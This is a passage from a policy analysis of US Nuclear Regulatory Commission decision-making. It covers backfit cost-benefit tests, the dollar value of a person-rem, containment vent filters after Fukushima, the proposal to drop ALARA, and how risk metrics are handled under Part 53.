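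Most plants have too little calculated risk for any single change to reduce it by a clearly substantial amount. If a plant has a CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵, a change that prevented every core damage accident would lower it by only 4 × 10⁻⁵. Only a plant at or above the benchmark of 10⁻⁴ has enough calculated risk for a clearly substantial reduction. This fits the commissioners' 1990 instruction to treat the goals as a definition of "how safe is safe enough". Under this test, an optimistic PRA protects an owner from new requirements, because a risk that the analysts left out cannot count toward the reduction.

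The screen is also much harder to pass than the test for changes that owners request. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC might let an owner retire a pump even though CDF rises by 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the agency later wanted to require the pump again for reasons other than compliance or adequate protection, it would have to argue that a reduction of 5 × 10⁻⁶ was substantial, even though that is only one-twentieth of the amount that clearly qualifies. A gap this wide makes small increases in risk easier to approve than to reverse, although some difference is justified because owners need assurance that the NRC will not keep changing its mind.

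### From $1,000 to $5,200

The NRC first set a dollar value for a person-rem in 1975, to decide how much equipment a plant needed to treat its routine releases. *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (2022) reports that published studies valued avoiding a person-rem at between $10 and $980. The commissioners found no consensus and adopted $1,000 as an interim measure. The figure also became standard for accidents, including in the cost guideline of the 1983 trial safety goals. In 1985 the staff decided that the same $1,000 should also cover offsite property damage, which implicitly reduced the part left for health.

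By the 1990s, as the NRC noted in a review of how other agencies valued such risks, inflation had eroded the $1,000 and scientists had raised their estimates of the cancer risk from radiation. In 1995 the agency replaced the figure with one it could derive, by multiplying two quantities:

| | 1975 | 1995 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | Not used | $3 million | $9.0 million |
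| Risk of harm per person-rem | Not used | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Value of a person-rem | $1,000 | $2,000 | $5,200 |
| Harm included | Health, and from 1985 also property | Fatal and nonfatal cancer, hereditary effects | Fatal cancer |

The value of a statistical life is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $9 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists estimate this value largely from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. The NRC averaged the Environmental Protection Agency's figure of $8.7 million and the Department of Transportation's $9.3 million instead of doing its own research.

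The second quantity also comes from the Environmental Protection Agency. It estimates that 1 rem to each of 10,000 people would cause about 5.8 fatal cancers. The current value is therefore

$9.0 million × (5.8 × 10⁻⁴) = $5,220,

which the NRC rounds to $5,200.

Discounting offset most of the 1995 increase from $1,000 to $2,000 per person-rem. The NRC had not discounted the old figure, so a person-rem avoided 20 years later counted as much as one avoided immediately, but it did discount the new one. At 7% a year, discounting reduces a constant yearly benefit over 20 years by 47%, so $2,000 was equivalent to about $1,060 on the old basis. The main gain came from counting property damage separately, which the staff now did. The NRC then kept the figure at $2,000 for two decades without adjusting it for inflation.

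Both inputs are uncertain. The 90% confidence range for the cancer risk is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.0 × 10⁻³. The NRC asks analysts to repeat their calculations with values of $2,600 and $7,800 per person-rem, which covers a 50% error in one input. If both inputs were off by 50% in the same direction, the value could be as low as about $1,300 or as high as about $11,700.

The 2022 policy also includes a formula for updating the dollar value. Analysts multiply the value by the rise in consumer prices and by the square root of the growth in real earnings. The NRC's example for 2016 gives $5,300. It counts some inflation twice because it uses earnings not adjusted for inflation, but over two years the error is too small to matter. The NRC still listed $5,200 in July 2026. Since 2014, prices have risen roughly 36% and real earnings roughly 10%, so the formula gives about $7,400. An analyst who compares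 $5,200 with today's construction costs therefore undervalues dose by almost a third.

### A $1 million fix

Suppose a $1 million modification would lower a plant's CDF by 10⁻⁵ a year, and that each accident it prevented would have exposed the public to 2 million person-rem. It would avoid an average of 20 person-rem a year, worth $104,000 at $5,200 each. If the plant will run for another 20 years, the whole stream is worth $1.1 million today at a discount rate of 7%, slightly more than the modification costs. At the old value of $2,000, it is worth only $0.42 million:

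| Value of a person-rem | Benefit per year | 20 years at 7% | 20 years at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $40,000 | $0.42 million | $0.60 million |
| $2,600 | $52,000 | $0.55 million | $0.77 million |
| $5,200 | $104,000 | $1.10 million | $1.55 million |
| $7,800 | $156,000 | $1.65 million | $2.32 million |

The modification may still fail the first test, since its reduction in CDF is a tenth of what would clearly be substantial. The cost comparison is also inconclusive, because every result in the table is within a factor of five of $1 million, and the NRC says it typically relies more on other considerations when costs and benefits are close, for example within a factor of five. The estimated reduction in CDF could easily be wrong by more than a factor of five.

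For this reason the agency expected the higher value to change few, if any, past decisions, and it did not reopen them. It added that the factors behind the increase had also raised the cost of modifying plants. This argument is only partly convincing, because consumer prices rose by about 55% between 1995 and 2014 while the value of a person-rem rose by 160%, so a proposal that narrowly failed at $2,000 might well pass today.

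The $104,000 covers only deaths from cancer. It leaves out nonfatal cancers, for which the NRC was still developing a method in 2022, and prompt deaths, because the agency considers it wrong to put a price on a particular person's life and prefers to handle such cases individually. Analysts have to add the costs of evacuation, contaminated property, cleanup and the wrecked plant separately, and these can be larger than the health costs. At $5,200 each, the 2 million person-rem are worth $10.4 billion. If the same accident also did $50 billion of economic damage, preventing it would be worth another $500,000 a year, or $5.3 million over the plant's remaining life, and the modification would easily pay for itself.

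### Contaminated land and lost property

After Fukushima, the ACRS wanted to explore broader changes, which could have led to a policy statement on offsite property damage modeled on the safety goals. Three of its members dissented because they thought updating the cost-benefit guidance would correct the existing inconsistencies and keep regulation stable. The commissioners chose the update, and one result was the new dollar value of a person-rem.

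Economic damage still counts in only one of the backfit rule's two tests. Avoided property damage helps to justify a requirement's cost, but it does not by itself satisfy the first test, which requires a "substantial increase" in protection of health and safety or of national security. A device that did nothing to prevent core damage but kept cesium off farmland after everyone had evacuated might save billions of dollars in an accident and still fail that test. A filter on a containment vent is close to being such a device.

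### Filters for containment vents

In 2012, the United States had 31 boiling-water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments, which are relatively small. Several Fukushima reactors had the Mark I type. If cooling fails, steam and hydrogen can raise the pressure until the containment breaks. Operators can prevent this by opening a vent, but if the core is damaged, radioactive material escapes with the gas. An external filter would trap much of that material.

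In March 2012 the NRC ordered the owners of these reactors to have reliable vents. It treated the order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not consider cost. That November, in SECY-12-0157, the staff recommended that the vents also withstand severe accident conditions and have filters. Because these requirements went beyond adequate protection, they had to pass the backfit test. The calculated benefit of the filters was less than their cost, but the staff recommended them on qualitative grounds, including defense in depth, the importance of containment when the core is already damaged, and the uncertainty of the estimates.

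The size of the shortfall depends on how often the filter would be needed. Suppose a filter costs $15 million, roughly what the staff expected, at a plant with a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Over 20 years at a 7% discount rate, it would have to avert about $71 billion of harm in each core damage accident to pay for itself. If all of that harm were radiation dose valued at $2,000 per person-rem, the filter would have to avert about 35 million person-rem per accident. At $4,000 per person-rem, an alternative the staff also used in its work after Fukushima, it would have to avert half as much dose. If the true CDF were ten times higher, averting about $7 billion of harm per accident would be enough.

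In March 2013 the commissioners accepted half of the recommendation. They required vents that would work in a severe accident, but told the staff to study filtering through rulemaking, a slower process, and to consider methods that used the plant's existing equipment. For example, adding water to the containment cools the damaged fuel and traps some of the radioactive material. The commissioners also asked for a separate paper on how far qualitative factors should influence such decisions.

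The staff's later analysis weakened the case for filters. SECY-15-0085, sent to the commissioners in June 2015, estimated that a neighbor's risk of fatal cancer from these accidents was already less than a tenth of the health objective. In August the commissioners decided to rely on the vent order and make no further rule. The result follows fairly directly from the choice of measure, because the health objective counts only deaths and most neighbors would probably evacuate, whereas much of a filter's value lies in keeping land habitable.

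The dispute over qualitative factors extended beyond filters. If the staff could override an unfavorable calculation by citing defense in depth, almost any requirement could pass, and owners would again face the unpredictable backfits that the 1985 rule was supposed to stop. But the main purpose of defense in depth is to protect against failures that a regulator's models omit, and a regulator that counted only calculated benefits could hardly ever require such protection. In March 2015 the commissioners told the staff to quantify costs as far as possible and to use qualitative factors in limited cases, where it lacked the methods or data for a calculation.

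This compromise uses qualitative factors in place of missing numbers, but the staff had cited such factors in support of filters mainly because it distrusted the numbers it had. A break-even calculation would handle that problem better. An official who supports filters would have to explain why the true frequency might be ten times higher, or why an accident might cost $71 billion, and others could then challenge a specific claim. The decision would still require judgment, but citing "defense in depth" would no longer be enough to settle it.

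### The proposal to drop ALARA

The NRC also requires owners to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) in everyday operation. This means making every reasonable effort to stay as far below the legal limits as is practical, taking cost into account. ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to dose, however small the dose.

The May 2025 executive order told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) standard. According to AIP science policy news, the order described both as lacking a sound scientific basis. The agency's July 2026 proposal would drop ALARA and instead require facilities to take specified precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limits. Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) gives August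 31 as the deadline for comments.

The NRC called its existing standards sound and protective, and did not conclude that the science was wrong. It said the main problem was how people applied the standards. Owners and inspectors had no clear point at which a dose was low enough, so some kept spending to reduce doses that were already tiny. The agency estimated that the change would save industry $9.53 million a year, and would save state regulators and the NRC about another $0.95 million. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at existing plants. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports his argument that designers of new reactors face a "moving target" because they cannot tell how much shielding the NRC will consider reasonable. This is the stronger argument, since shielding is expensive to add once a plant exists.

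The NRC also pointed out that owners generally spend much more to avoid a person-rem than the agency's official value. That is weaker evidence of waste, because the agency had called such spending valid in 2022 on the grounds that a plant has a limited number of skilled workers and each has a dose limit. An owner who pays $20,000 to avoid a person-rem may be keeping a welder available for work as well as reducing the risk of cancer.

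The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) accuses the NRC of bending to political pressure and weakening protections while confirming the science behind them. Recent evidence partly supports the critics. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, two large ongoing studies of radiation workers have so far found a linear association between dose and the risk of some cancers, even at low doses. The NRC replies that the effect of very small doses is too hard to separate from the many cancers people get anyway. That is true, but it doesn't establish whether the effect is zero.

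Doses could also rise toward the limits. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) quotes Nieh as saying that the standards for exposure are not changing. The numerical limits would stay the same, but the proposal would let workers exceed certain annual limits if their total dose over several years stayed low enough, and would allow case-by-case exceptions to the public limits.

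A small increase in worker doses would cancel the savings. At the NRC's value of $5,200 per person-rem, the total savings of about $10.5 million a year are worth 2,000 person-rem. If 100,000 workers each received an extra 0.02 rem a year, which is 0.4% of the usual annual limit of 5 rem, the added harm would equal the savings. At the inflation-adjusted value of $7,400, about 1,400 person-rem would cancel them.

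This calculation, like every use of the person-rem, depends on the linear no-threshold model. A reactor accident that causes 2 million person-rem may give 2 million people 1 rem each. If doses that small were harmless, the health benefit of the $1 million modification would disappear. The NRC has so far kept the model for both radiation protection and backfits, and it cannot abandon the model for the first while using it to justify the second.

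The agency could also have supplied the missing stopping point. It has had one for routine releases since 1975. Once doses from these releases are below a few thousandths of a rem a year, designers need not add treatment equipment that costs more than $1,000 per person-rem avoided. A similar rule at $5,200 or $7,400 would let a designer work out how much shielding is reasonable, and would still require the cheap reductions that the proposal would leave to the owner.

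## Proposals after Fukushima to rebuild regulation around risk management

The tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 was higher than Japanese regulators had planned for. After the accident, the NRC asked a group of senior staff, the Near-Term Task Force, to look for weaknesses in its own rules. The group's first recommendation was to reorganize the rules to balance defense in depth and risk. In 2012 a second task force, under Commissioner George Apostolakis, proposed a reform covering everything the NRC regulates. By March 2016 the commissioners had rejected both proposals.

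### A patchwork outside the design basis

A plant's design basis includes the specified accidents that its safety systems must handle. The NRC had settled on most of these accidents more than 30 years earlier, and they still generally left out the combinations of failures that had mattered at Three Mile Island. In *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, Nourbakhsh, an adviser to the ACRS giving a personal view, writes that the agency had mostly tried to make severe accidents less likely and had imposed few requirements for coping with one. Nourbakhsh attributes this to a belief that defense in depth already made such accidents very improbable.

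Over the years the NRC added separate rules for particular dangers outside the design basis, such as a loss of all alternating-current power, a reactor that fails to shut down, a buildup of hydrogen, and the impact of an aircraft. Plant owners adopted other measures voluntarily, most importantly severe accident management guidelines for workers to follow once the core is damaged.

In July 2011 the Near-Term Task Force called the result a "patchwork". World Nuclear News' *Task force reports on US plant safety* quotes its complaint that all the pieces were important but owners and NRC inspectors did not treat them equally. According to Scientific American, the task force still found that letting American plants run posed no imminent risk.

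Its first recommendation was a "logical, systematic, and coherent regulatory framework" for adequate protection. The commissioners would issue a policy statement, and the staff would write rules to carry it out. The staff would also give defense in depth more weight in the agency's cost-benefit guidelines and search plant owners' past risk studies for gaps in the requirements. The policy would treat protection against some accidents beyond the original design basis as essential to adequate protection, which would have barred the NRC from rejecting such protection because of its cost.

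### The risk management proposal

The second task force began a month before the accident, when Chairman Gregory Jaczko asked Apostolakis to work out how the NRC should regulate in 10 to 15 years. Apostolakis, Lui and colleagues (2012) considered basing regulation on a single numerical criterion, but in *A Proposed Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (NUREG-2150) they chose an approach that combines risk assessment with traditional engineering. They found that the NRC used defense in depth inconsistently and had no guidance on how much was enough.

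The proposed risk management goal has two parts. The first is to have barriers, controls and trained people suited to the hazard, the ways it could cause harm, and the uncertainty about it. The second is to keep the risk acceptably low even if some or all of those protections fail. The second part would determine how much defense in depth is enough. Analysts would assume that a layer had failed and estimate the remaining risk, and the NRC would require more protection if that risk was too high. For reactors, the safety goals and their surrogates would help define "acceptably low". For minor uses of radioactive material, ordinary dose limits would often be enough.

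Officials throughout the agency would follow the same process for each decision: identify the issue, identify the options, analyze them, deliberate, carry out the decision and monitor the results. Most of this process was familiar from Regulatory Guide 1.174, but the guide covers only changes that reactor owners request.

For reactors, Apostolakis and colleagues wanted the NRC to update the list of design-basis accidents using operating experience and PRA, and to add a "design-enhancement" category for accidents beyond that list. Requirements in this category would use risk as the measure of safety, consider cost, apply site by site, and change as knowledge of the risk improved. The NRC would also have to assess earthquakes, floods and other external hazards by a consistent method, which it had not been doing.

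### A long loss of power at two plants

In a station blackout, a plant loses both outside power and its emergency generators. A 1988 rule requires every plant to cope with a blackout for a set time, often four or eight hours. The time depends on how many generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often outside power fails and how quickly it is likely to return. A flood that disables the generators and cuts the power lines for days does not fit this formula well. In 2012, after Fukushima, the NRC ordered every plant to have strategies, including portable equipment, for keeping its fuel cool in a much longer blackout.

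In *NRC Staff Recommendation for the Disposition of Recommendation 1*, Satorius classifies the 1988 rule as a safety enhancement that justified its cost and the 2012 order as necessary for adequate protection. The NRC therefore regulated two versions of the same accident on different legal grounds.

An invented example shows what the design-enhancement category would change. Suppose a flood cuts off all power for days once in 20,000 years at a riverside plant and once in 2 million years at a hilltop plant. Both plants can cope for eight hours without power, so both comply with the 1988 rule, but either flood would damage the core. For $20 million, each owner could buy portable pumps and generators that would prevent nine in ten of these accidents. An accident would cause $50 billion in economic damage and expose the public to 2 million person-rem, worth $4 billion at the $2,000 per person-rem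 the NRC used in 2012.

| | Riverside plant | Hilltop plant |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage from floods (per year) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Reduction from the equipment (per year) | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Benefit per year | $2.4 million | $24,000 |
| Benefit over 20 years at 7% | $26 million | $0.26 million |
| Required under the 2012 order | Yes | Yes |
| Worth its cost, as a design enhancement | Yes | No |

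The site-by-site approach saves the hilltop owner $20 million that would have added very little safety, but it depends on the estimated frequency of floods. If the estimate for the hilltop plant is 100 times too low, that plant is in as much danger as the other one and doesn't have the equipment. The mistake at Fukushima was underestimating the danger from the sea. With periodic updates, the NRC could correct such an error if new evidence arrived before a flood.

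The result also depends on which harms analysts count. If they counted only the radiation dose, the benefit at the riverside plant would be $1.9 million, and neither plant would need the equipment. Apostolakis and colleagues recognized that the NRC would have to reconsider its cost-benefit methods before it could use a category like this.

### How the proposals shrank

The staff took up both reports in December 2013, in a paper called SECY-13-0132. It proposed three smaller reforms: a "design-basis extension" category, a policy statement and criteria for defense in depth, and clearer rules on when the agency could rely on voluntary measures. The staff's category differed from those of both task forces:

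| | Near-Term Task Force | Apostolakis and colleagues | NRC staff, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Extended design basis | Design enhancement | Design-basis extension |
| Role of cost | None, because the requirements are part of adequate protection | Considered | Considered only for requirements beyond adequate protection |
| Application | New policy and rules for reactors | Site by site | General rules, for future requirements only |

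Under the staff's version, a new blackout rule would state its legal basis and performance goal. It would also specify the quality of the equipment, the records owners must keep, how they may make changes and what they must report. The staff would add the 1988 rule to the category without changing it. The approach would have made later rules more consistent, but it would not have helped the NRC discover which accidents needed a rule.

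In May 2014 the commissioners closed the Near-Term Task Force's first recommendation. They told the staff to reconsider the new category and the work on defense in depth along with the Apostolakis proposal.

*Recommendations on Issues Related to Implementation of a Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (SECY-15-0168; McCree, 2015) gave the commissioners the staff's conclusions that December. The staff considered three options. The NRC could keep its framework and improve it gradually. It could offer a voluntary alternative in which owners used PRA to drop or relax some design-basis requirements, provided they also fixed any serious weaknesses the PRA revealed. Or it could require every owner to have a PRA of a specified quality and build the new category on the results. The staff recommended the first option and advised against an agency-wide policy on risk management and a formal definition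 of adequate defense in depth.

The NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2015 Commission Papers* dates the commissioners' decision to March 9, 2016. They kept the existing framework and, as the Nuclear Energy Institute later reminded the NRC, ruled out formal agency-wide criteria for adequate defense in depth.

### Was the old framework good enough?

The staff argued for keeping the framework on the grounds that it worked. The agency had responded to Fukushima under it, and neither the owners nor the staff had to learn a new system. The staff had already said in 2013, in the NRC's *Detailed Discussion of Recommended Improvement Activities*, that the public would remain adequately protected without any of the three reforms the staff itself had proposed. It expected those reforms to improve safety only modestly. The staff also did not want to take people away from known problems to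 search for speculative ones.

Commissioner William Ostendorff defended the framework in a speech the day before the decision. In *The NRC's Post-Fukushima Actions as a Case Study for Regulatory Decision-Making*, Ostendorff (2016) said that each site had spent tens of millions of dollars on improvements and that owners' estimated core damage frequencies had fallen significantly. He also argued that when a proposal failed the cost-benefit test, this showed how much defense and margin the plants already had. That inference is weak because a proposal can also fail when analysts underestimate how often an accident will happen, as the hilltop example illustrates.

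The ACRS was not persuaded by the argument from success. Its letter to the chairman, *Draft SECY Paper, "Recommendations on Issues Related to Implementation"* (2015), pointed out that people had drawn similar conclusions after Three Mile Island. The committee wanted the NRC to assess risk comprehensively instead of often waiting for an event to expose a problem. The staff had already answered this criticism in 2013, saying that even PRA is reactive because, after the first search for weaknesses, it yields new insights only when an event reveals something the model missed or new evidence contradicts it. But that first search can find possible accidents that have never happened, and owners can repeat it when estimates of floods or earthquakes change.

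Cost was a stronger objection to the full proposal. Owners would have had to upgrade their PRAs and keep them current, and the Nuclear Energy Institute considered the plan unworkable for existing reactors. Even the voluntary option attracted little support. The ACRS thought owners were wary after a difficult experience with risk-informed fire protection, another complex voluntary program. It also reported that some owners were interested and urged the staff to work with them. McCree described the public comments as highly supportive of the existing framework, but only four commenters addressed that option. Three of the four were companies or an industry association, so their comments are much better evidence of what industry wanted than of wider public opinion.

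The cost argument is much weaker against criteria for defense in depth. The staff estimated that criteria for power reactors would take 6.3 staff-years over three to four years, which is not much for an agency with more than 3,000 employees. Mary Drouin, a staff member who formally dissented, thought 1 to 1.5 staff-years would be enough for the whole agency if it used work already done. The NRC's lawyers said the staff might have overstated the difficulty. The lawyers expected criteria to make decisions more consistent and open, save work on later cases, and strengthen the agency's position in court. The staff agreed that criteria might help but still declined to spend the money.

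A better reason for refusing was doubt that anyone could write good criteria. EnergySolutions, a nuclear services company, warned that a single approach might not suit reactors, waste and security alike. An association of the state agencies that regulate most users of radioactive materials was unsure whether the reactor definition would work for those users. Criteria based on risk estimates would also face the paradox that Dana Powers noticed. Nourbakhsh suggested relying on risk assessment where uncertainty and stakes are low, and on traditional defense in depth where both are high. The ACRS was more hopeful and thought a risk-informed framework could objectively measure how well barriers work, including the uncertainties. But it was willing to postpone a policy statement until the NRC committed to such a framework.

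Nourbakhsh also proposed requiring plants to keep the dose at their boundary within existing licensing limits for any type of accident expected to release radioactivity more than once in a million years. The public could then see which accidents the NRC was prepared to leave without such a limit. Apostolakis and colleagues argued more generally that adopting risk management as the agency's objective would acknowledge that adequate protection does not mean absolute safety. Being open about the remaining risk is the best argument for rebuilding regulation, because a collection of separate rules does not specify how much risk remains after owners comply with all of them.

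Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) said in *Five Years Later, NRC Has Made Only Limited Progress* that rejecting the recommendation would leave the rules "full of holes" where regulators might overlook an accident. The commissioners had left one known gap the previous summer. The staff wanted to make severe accident management guidelines compulsory and called them "an essential part of the regulatory framework", as quoted in the UCS's *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans*. But the staff estimated only a small safety benefit and could not show that it outweighed the cost. It cited defense in depth, as it had for filtered vents, and the commissioners again refused. Criteria might not have changed the outcome, but they would have given the staff a more definite basis for its argument.

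### What survived

The staff promised internal guidance so that each new reactor rule would cover the same points as the staff's abandoned category, from performance goals to reporting. It also revised the discussion of defense in depth in Regulatory Guide 1.174.

The largest surviving piece of the proposals is the rule on beyond-design-basis events, which the commissioners decided on January 24, 2019, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2016 Commission Papers*. It turned the 2012 orders on long blackouts and spent fuel pool instruments into general requirements for current and future plants, with provisions for equipment, training and later changes. In those respects it resembles the category the staff had proposed in 2013. The staff also wanted owners to protect their emergency strategies against updated estimates of floods and earthquakes, but a majority of the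 commissioners removed that requirement and left the NRC to handle the new estimates plant by plant. At the riverside plant, the general rule would require the owner to have the portable pumps, but would not by itself require the owner to move them if a new study predicted higher water.

McCree had expected a risk-informed framework to be most useful for new types of reactor, and the NRC included a category of beyond-design-basis events in its draft rules for them. For existing types, the agency returned to large-scale reform only after the 2025 executive order demanded a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Power Magazine counts 17 measures in the package the NRC proposed in July 2026. The NRC acknowledged that some of the measures had not been priorities before the order.

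## Whether to make the health objectives binding

The NRC decided in 2016 to keep its framework for existing reactors, but it still had no good way to license very different designs. In the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, Congress ordered the agency to write an optional licensing rule that would suit any type of reactor. The NRC issued that rule, 10 CFR Part 53, in March 2026. In an earlier draft, its staff had proposed turning the two quantitative health objectives (QHOs) from goals into a legal limit on each new plant. The commissioners rejected that proposal in 2024 and decided that each applicant should instead propose a "comprehensive risk metric", a measure of the plant's overall risk, subject to NRC approval.

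### Why the staff wanted a limit

The older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, mostly specify which accidents the designer of a light-water reactor must plan for and what the equipment must be able to do. Part 53 is meant to be "performance-based", setting the result and letting the designer choose how to achieve it. The NRC's *Part 53*, an overview of the final rule, explains that the rule drops the single failure criterion, under which a safety system must still work if any one component fails. The rule also drops the separate assessment of a large aircraft hitting the plant.

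The staff explained its proposal in the NRC's *Alternative Approaches Considered for Selected Topics*, which accompanied the draft. The old requirements protect the public through their combined effect, so a rule that omits many of them needs another way to limit a plant's total risk. If a designer showed that each of 200 possible accidents adds an acceptably small risk, the plant could satisfy a rule about single accidents, but its total risk could still be too high.

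Under the staff's proposal, the QHOs would have been one of several criteria for deciding whether a plant was safe enough, alongside a dose criterion for design-basis accidents and a requirement for defense in depth. Making the QHOs binding was not a new idea. The ACRS's *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing* (2005) discusses an earlier staff recommendation that each new plant should have to meet the QHOs.

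The staff considered three alternatives to the quantitative health objectives (QHOs). The first was to use surrogates such as core damage frequency (CDF), which are easier to estimate but depend on the type of reactor. The second was to develop new safety goals. This would have delayed the rule, and the staff doubted that it could easily replace objectives based partly on how much risk society accepts. The third was to set no limit on total risk. The staff would then have had to write other requirements to serve the same purpose, and earlier attempts to do so had mostly started from the QHOs.

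This is the best argument for the proposal. David Petti, a member of the ACRS, made a similar point to the commissioners in June 2023. He said that without such a metric the rule would have "a hole", and that the staff might feel compelled to fill it with additional requirements that would be harder to apply to every technology.

### The commissioners' votes

The four commissioners voted between July and December 2023, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024). All four opposed making the QHOs the required measure, but they disagreed about what should replace them.

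Commissioner Annie Caputo deleted the paragraph and wanted no replacement. In *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*, she objected that it would have set "risk-based limits". She cited the 1990 ruling, repeated in the commissioners' 1995 policy on PRA, that the goals apply generically and not to single plants. She also argued that the law requires the NRC to consider cost in every regulatory action except those necessary for adequate protection, and that a limit based on risk alone would leave cost out.

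The other three wanted applicants to define a metric. According to White, David Wright would have let them choose the QHOs, a surrogate such as CDF, or a new metric they could justify. Christopher Hanson, the chair, thought making the QHOs the only permitted measure might be "unnecessarily inflexible".

Bradley Crowell was the most sympathetic to the staff. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-23-0021*, he reasoned that if applicants were going to meet the QHOs anyway, it might make little difference whether the QHOs were a rule or a policy. He agreed with Hanson's approach but warned that the public's first formal chance to challenge an applicant's metric might be a legal hearing on the license, whereas the public can comment on a number in a proposed rule. Opponents of a plant normally cannot challenge an NRC rule in such a hearing, but they can challenge a metric that appears only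 in guidance, so a flexible standard could mean arguing about the metric again for every plant. Crowell wanted the staff to publish each proposed metric for comment and eventually write the accepted ones into the regulations.

The agency's secretary relayed the joint decision in March 2024 in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2024). The staff was to have applicants propose one or more metrics and explain how they calculated them. Together, the metrics should approximate the total risk from all hazards and all operating conditions, as far as practicable. The staff was also to look for ways to stop owners from changing an approved metric without permission, but owners would not have to show continuously that they still met it. Hanson and Crowell said that the metric was not a "speed limit".

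The memorandum contains no reason for rejecting the QHOs, and the main reason in Caputo's vote does not fit the commissioners' decision. If risk estimates are too uncertain to determine whether a single plant meets a national goal, they are also too uncertain to determine whether it meets a goal its designer proposed. The principle that goals apply generically supports Caputo's own position of having no number at all. The joint decision makes more sense as a judgment that one pair of numbers would not suit every kind of reactor.

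Her argument about cost is harder to answer. The staff could have replied that under Part 53 the QHOs would help provide adequate protection, so cost did not matter. But that reply would have brought the NRC close to defining adequate protection numerically, which it had always refused to do.

### What § 53.220 says

The final text covers "licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents". Licensing-basis events are all the events an applicant must analyze, from fairly common disturbances to very unlikely accidents. A separate section covers design-basis accidents, for which designers use a reference dose of 25 rem.

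For the other events, eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires an analysis with "comprehensive risk metrics that satisfy associated risk performance objectives". A metric is the quantity analysts calculate, such as a neighbor's yearly risk of prompt death, and the objective is the value it must satisfy, such as 5 × 10⁻⁷. The requirement does not specify either one or who should choose them. NRC (2026), in its responses to public comments on the rule, confirms that applicants may propose their own.

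The objectives must be "acceptable to" the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety". The first phrase gives the agency the final decision. The second gives it a reason to refuse if the objective itself allows too much risk, even when the calculation is sound. That phrase also adds a second undefined standard to the one in the Atomic Energy Act.

One commenter complained that the proposed rule used "adequate protection", "appropriate level of safety", "acceptable risk" and "safe enough" interchangeably. The NRC answered that it had chosen different terms on purpose. Adequate protection is the minimum the Act requires. An appropriate level of safety is what the applicant's metric must provide, and it is one component of the finding of adequate protection.

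Another objection was that a measure of overall plant risk that shows an appropriate level of safety should also show adequate protection. The NRC's position has some merit, because the metric measures calculated risk, and a calculation can omit an accident or get its frequency wrong. That is why the rule separately requires defense in depth, which bars an applicant from relying exclusively on a single engineered feature, human action or program to deal with the whole range of events. Still, the NRC's answer explains only how the two standards are related, so an applicant cannot learn from it whether a risk of 10⁻⁶ would be appropriate.

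The final rule also lets applicants use other systematic evaluations of risk, alone or with a PRA, whereas the draft required a PRA. This helps designers who lack the data for a full PRA, but it will make different applicants' results harder to compare.

### How the health objectives survive in guidance

Using the QHOs is still the easiest way to comply. The NRC names them as one acceptable approach, and it based much of Part 53 on the Licensing Modernization Project, an industry program that already used the QHOs. The project's method is in NEI 18-04, the 2019 guidance for advanced reactors that the NRC endorsed in 2020.

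The method's main tool is a frequency-consequence target, a line on a chart. Designers plot each event by how often it is expected to happen and the dose a person at the site boundary would receive in the following 30 days. The line allows 1 rem for an event expected once in 100 years, 25 rem for one expected once in 10,000 years, and 750 rem, which would probably be fatal, for one expected once in 2 million years. Between the last two points, it allows about 110 rem for an event expected once in 100,000 years.

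The NRC does not treat the frequency-consequence (F-C) target as an acceptance limit. Designers use events near or above it to decide where to add protection or which equipment deserves the most attention. NEI 18-04 describes the target as "a tool for focusing attention on matters important to managing risks". When the NRC staff quoted this sentence in support of its draft, it replaced "F-C Target" with "acceptance criteria" and explained in a footnote that the terminology differed. The change shows how a planning tool can be recast as an acceptance criterion when a regulator moves it into a rule.

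The line also applies to one event at a time. Ten different events could each fall on the line by giving a dose of 750 rem once in 2 million years. Together they would expose someone at the boundary to a probably fatal dose once in 200,000 years, a risk ten times the prompt-death objective. Under NEI 18-04, designers therefore also add up the risk from all the events and compare the totals with the two QHOs.

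Some commenters thought the QHOs would remain compulsory in practice. Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies called § 53.220 a "back-door" way around the commissioners' decision. The NRC denied that applicants would have to default to the QHOs, and said it planned to issue guidance, Regulatory Guide 1.263, on proposing other metrics. But it acknowledged that past efforts to develop such measures had taken a lot of time and money. The agency itself tried for seven years to define a large release and failed. A company that needs a license soon has little reason to try to develop its own metric.

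### Whether a design criterion has to be measurable

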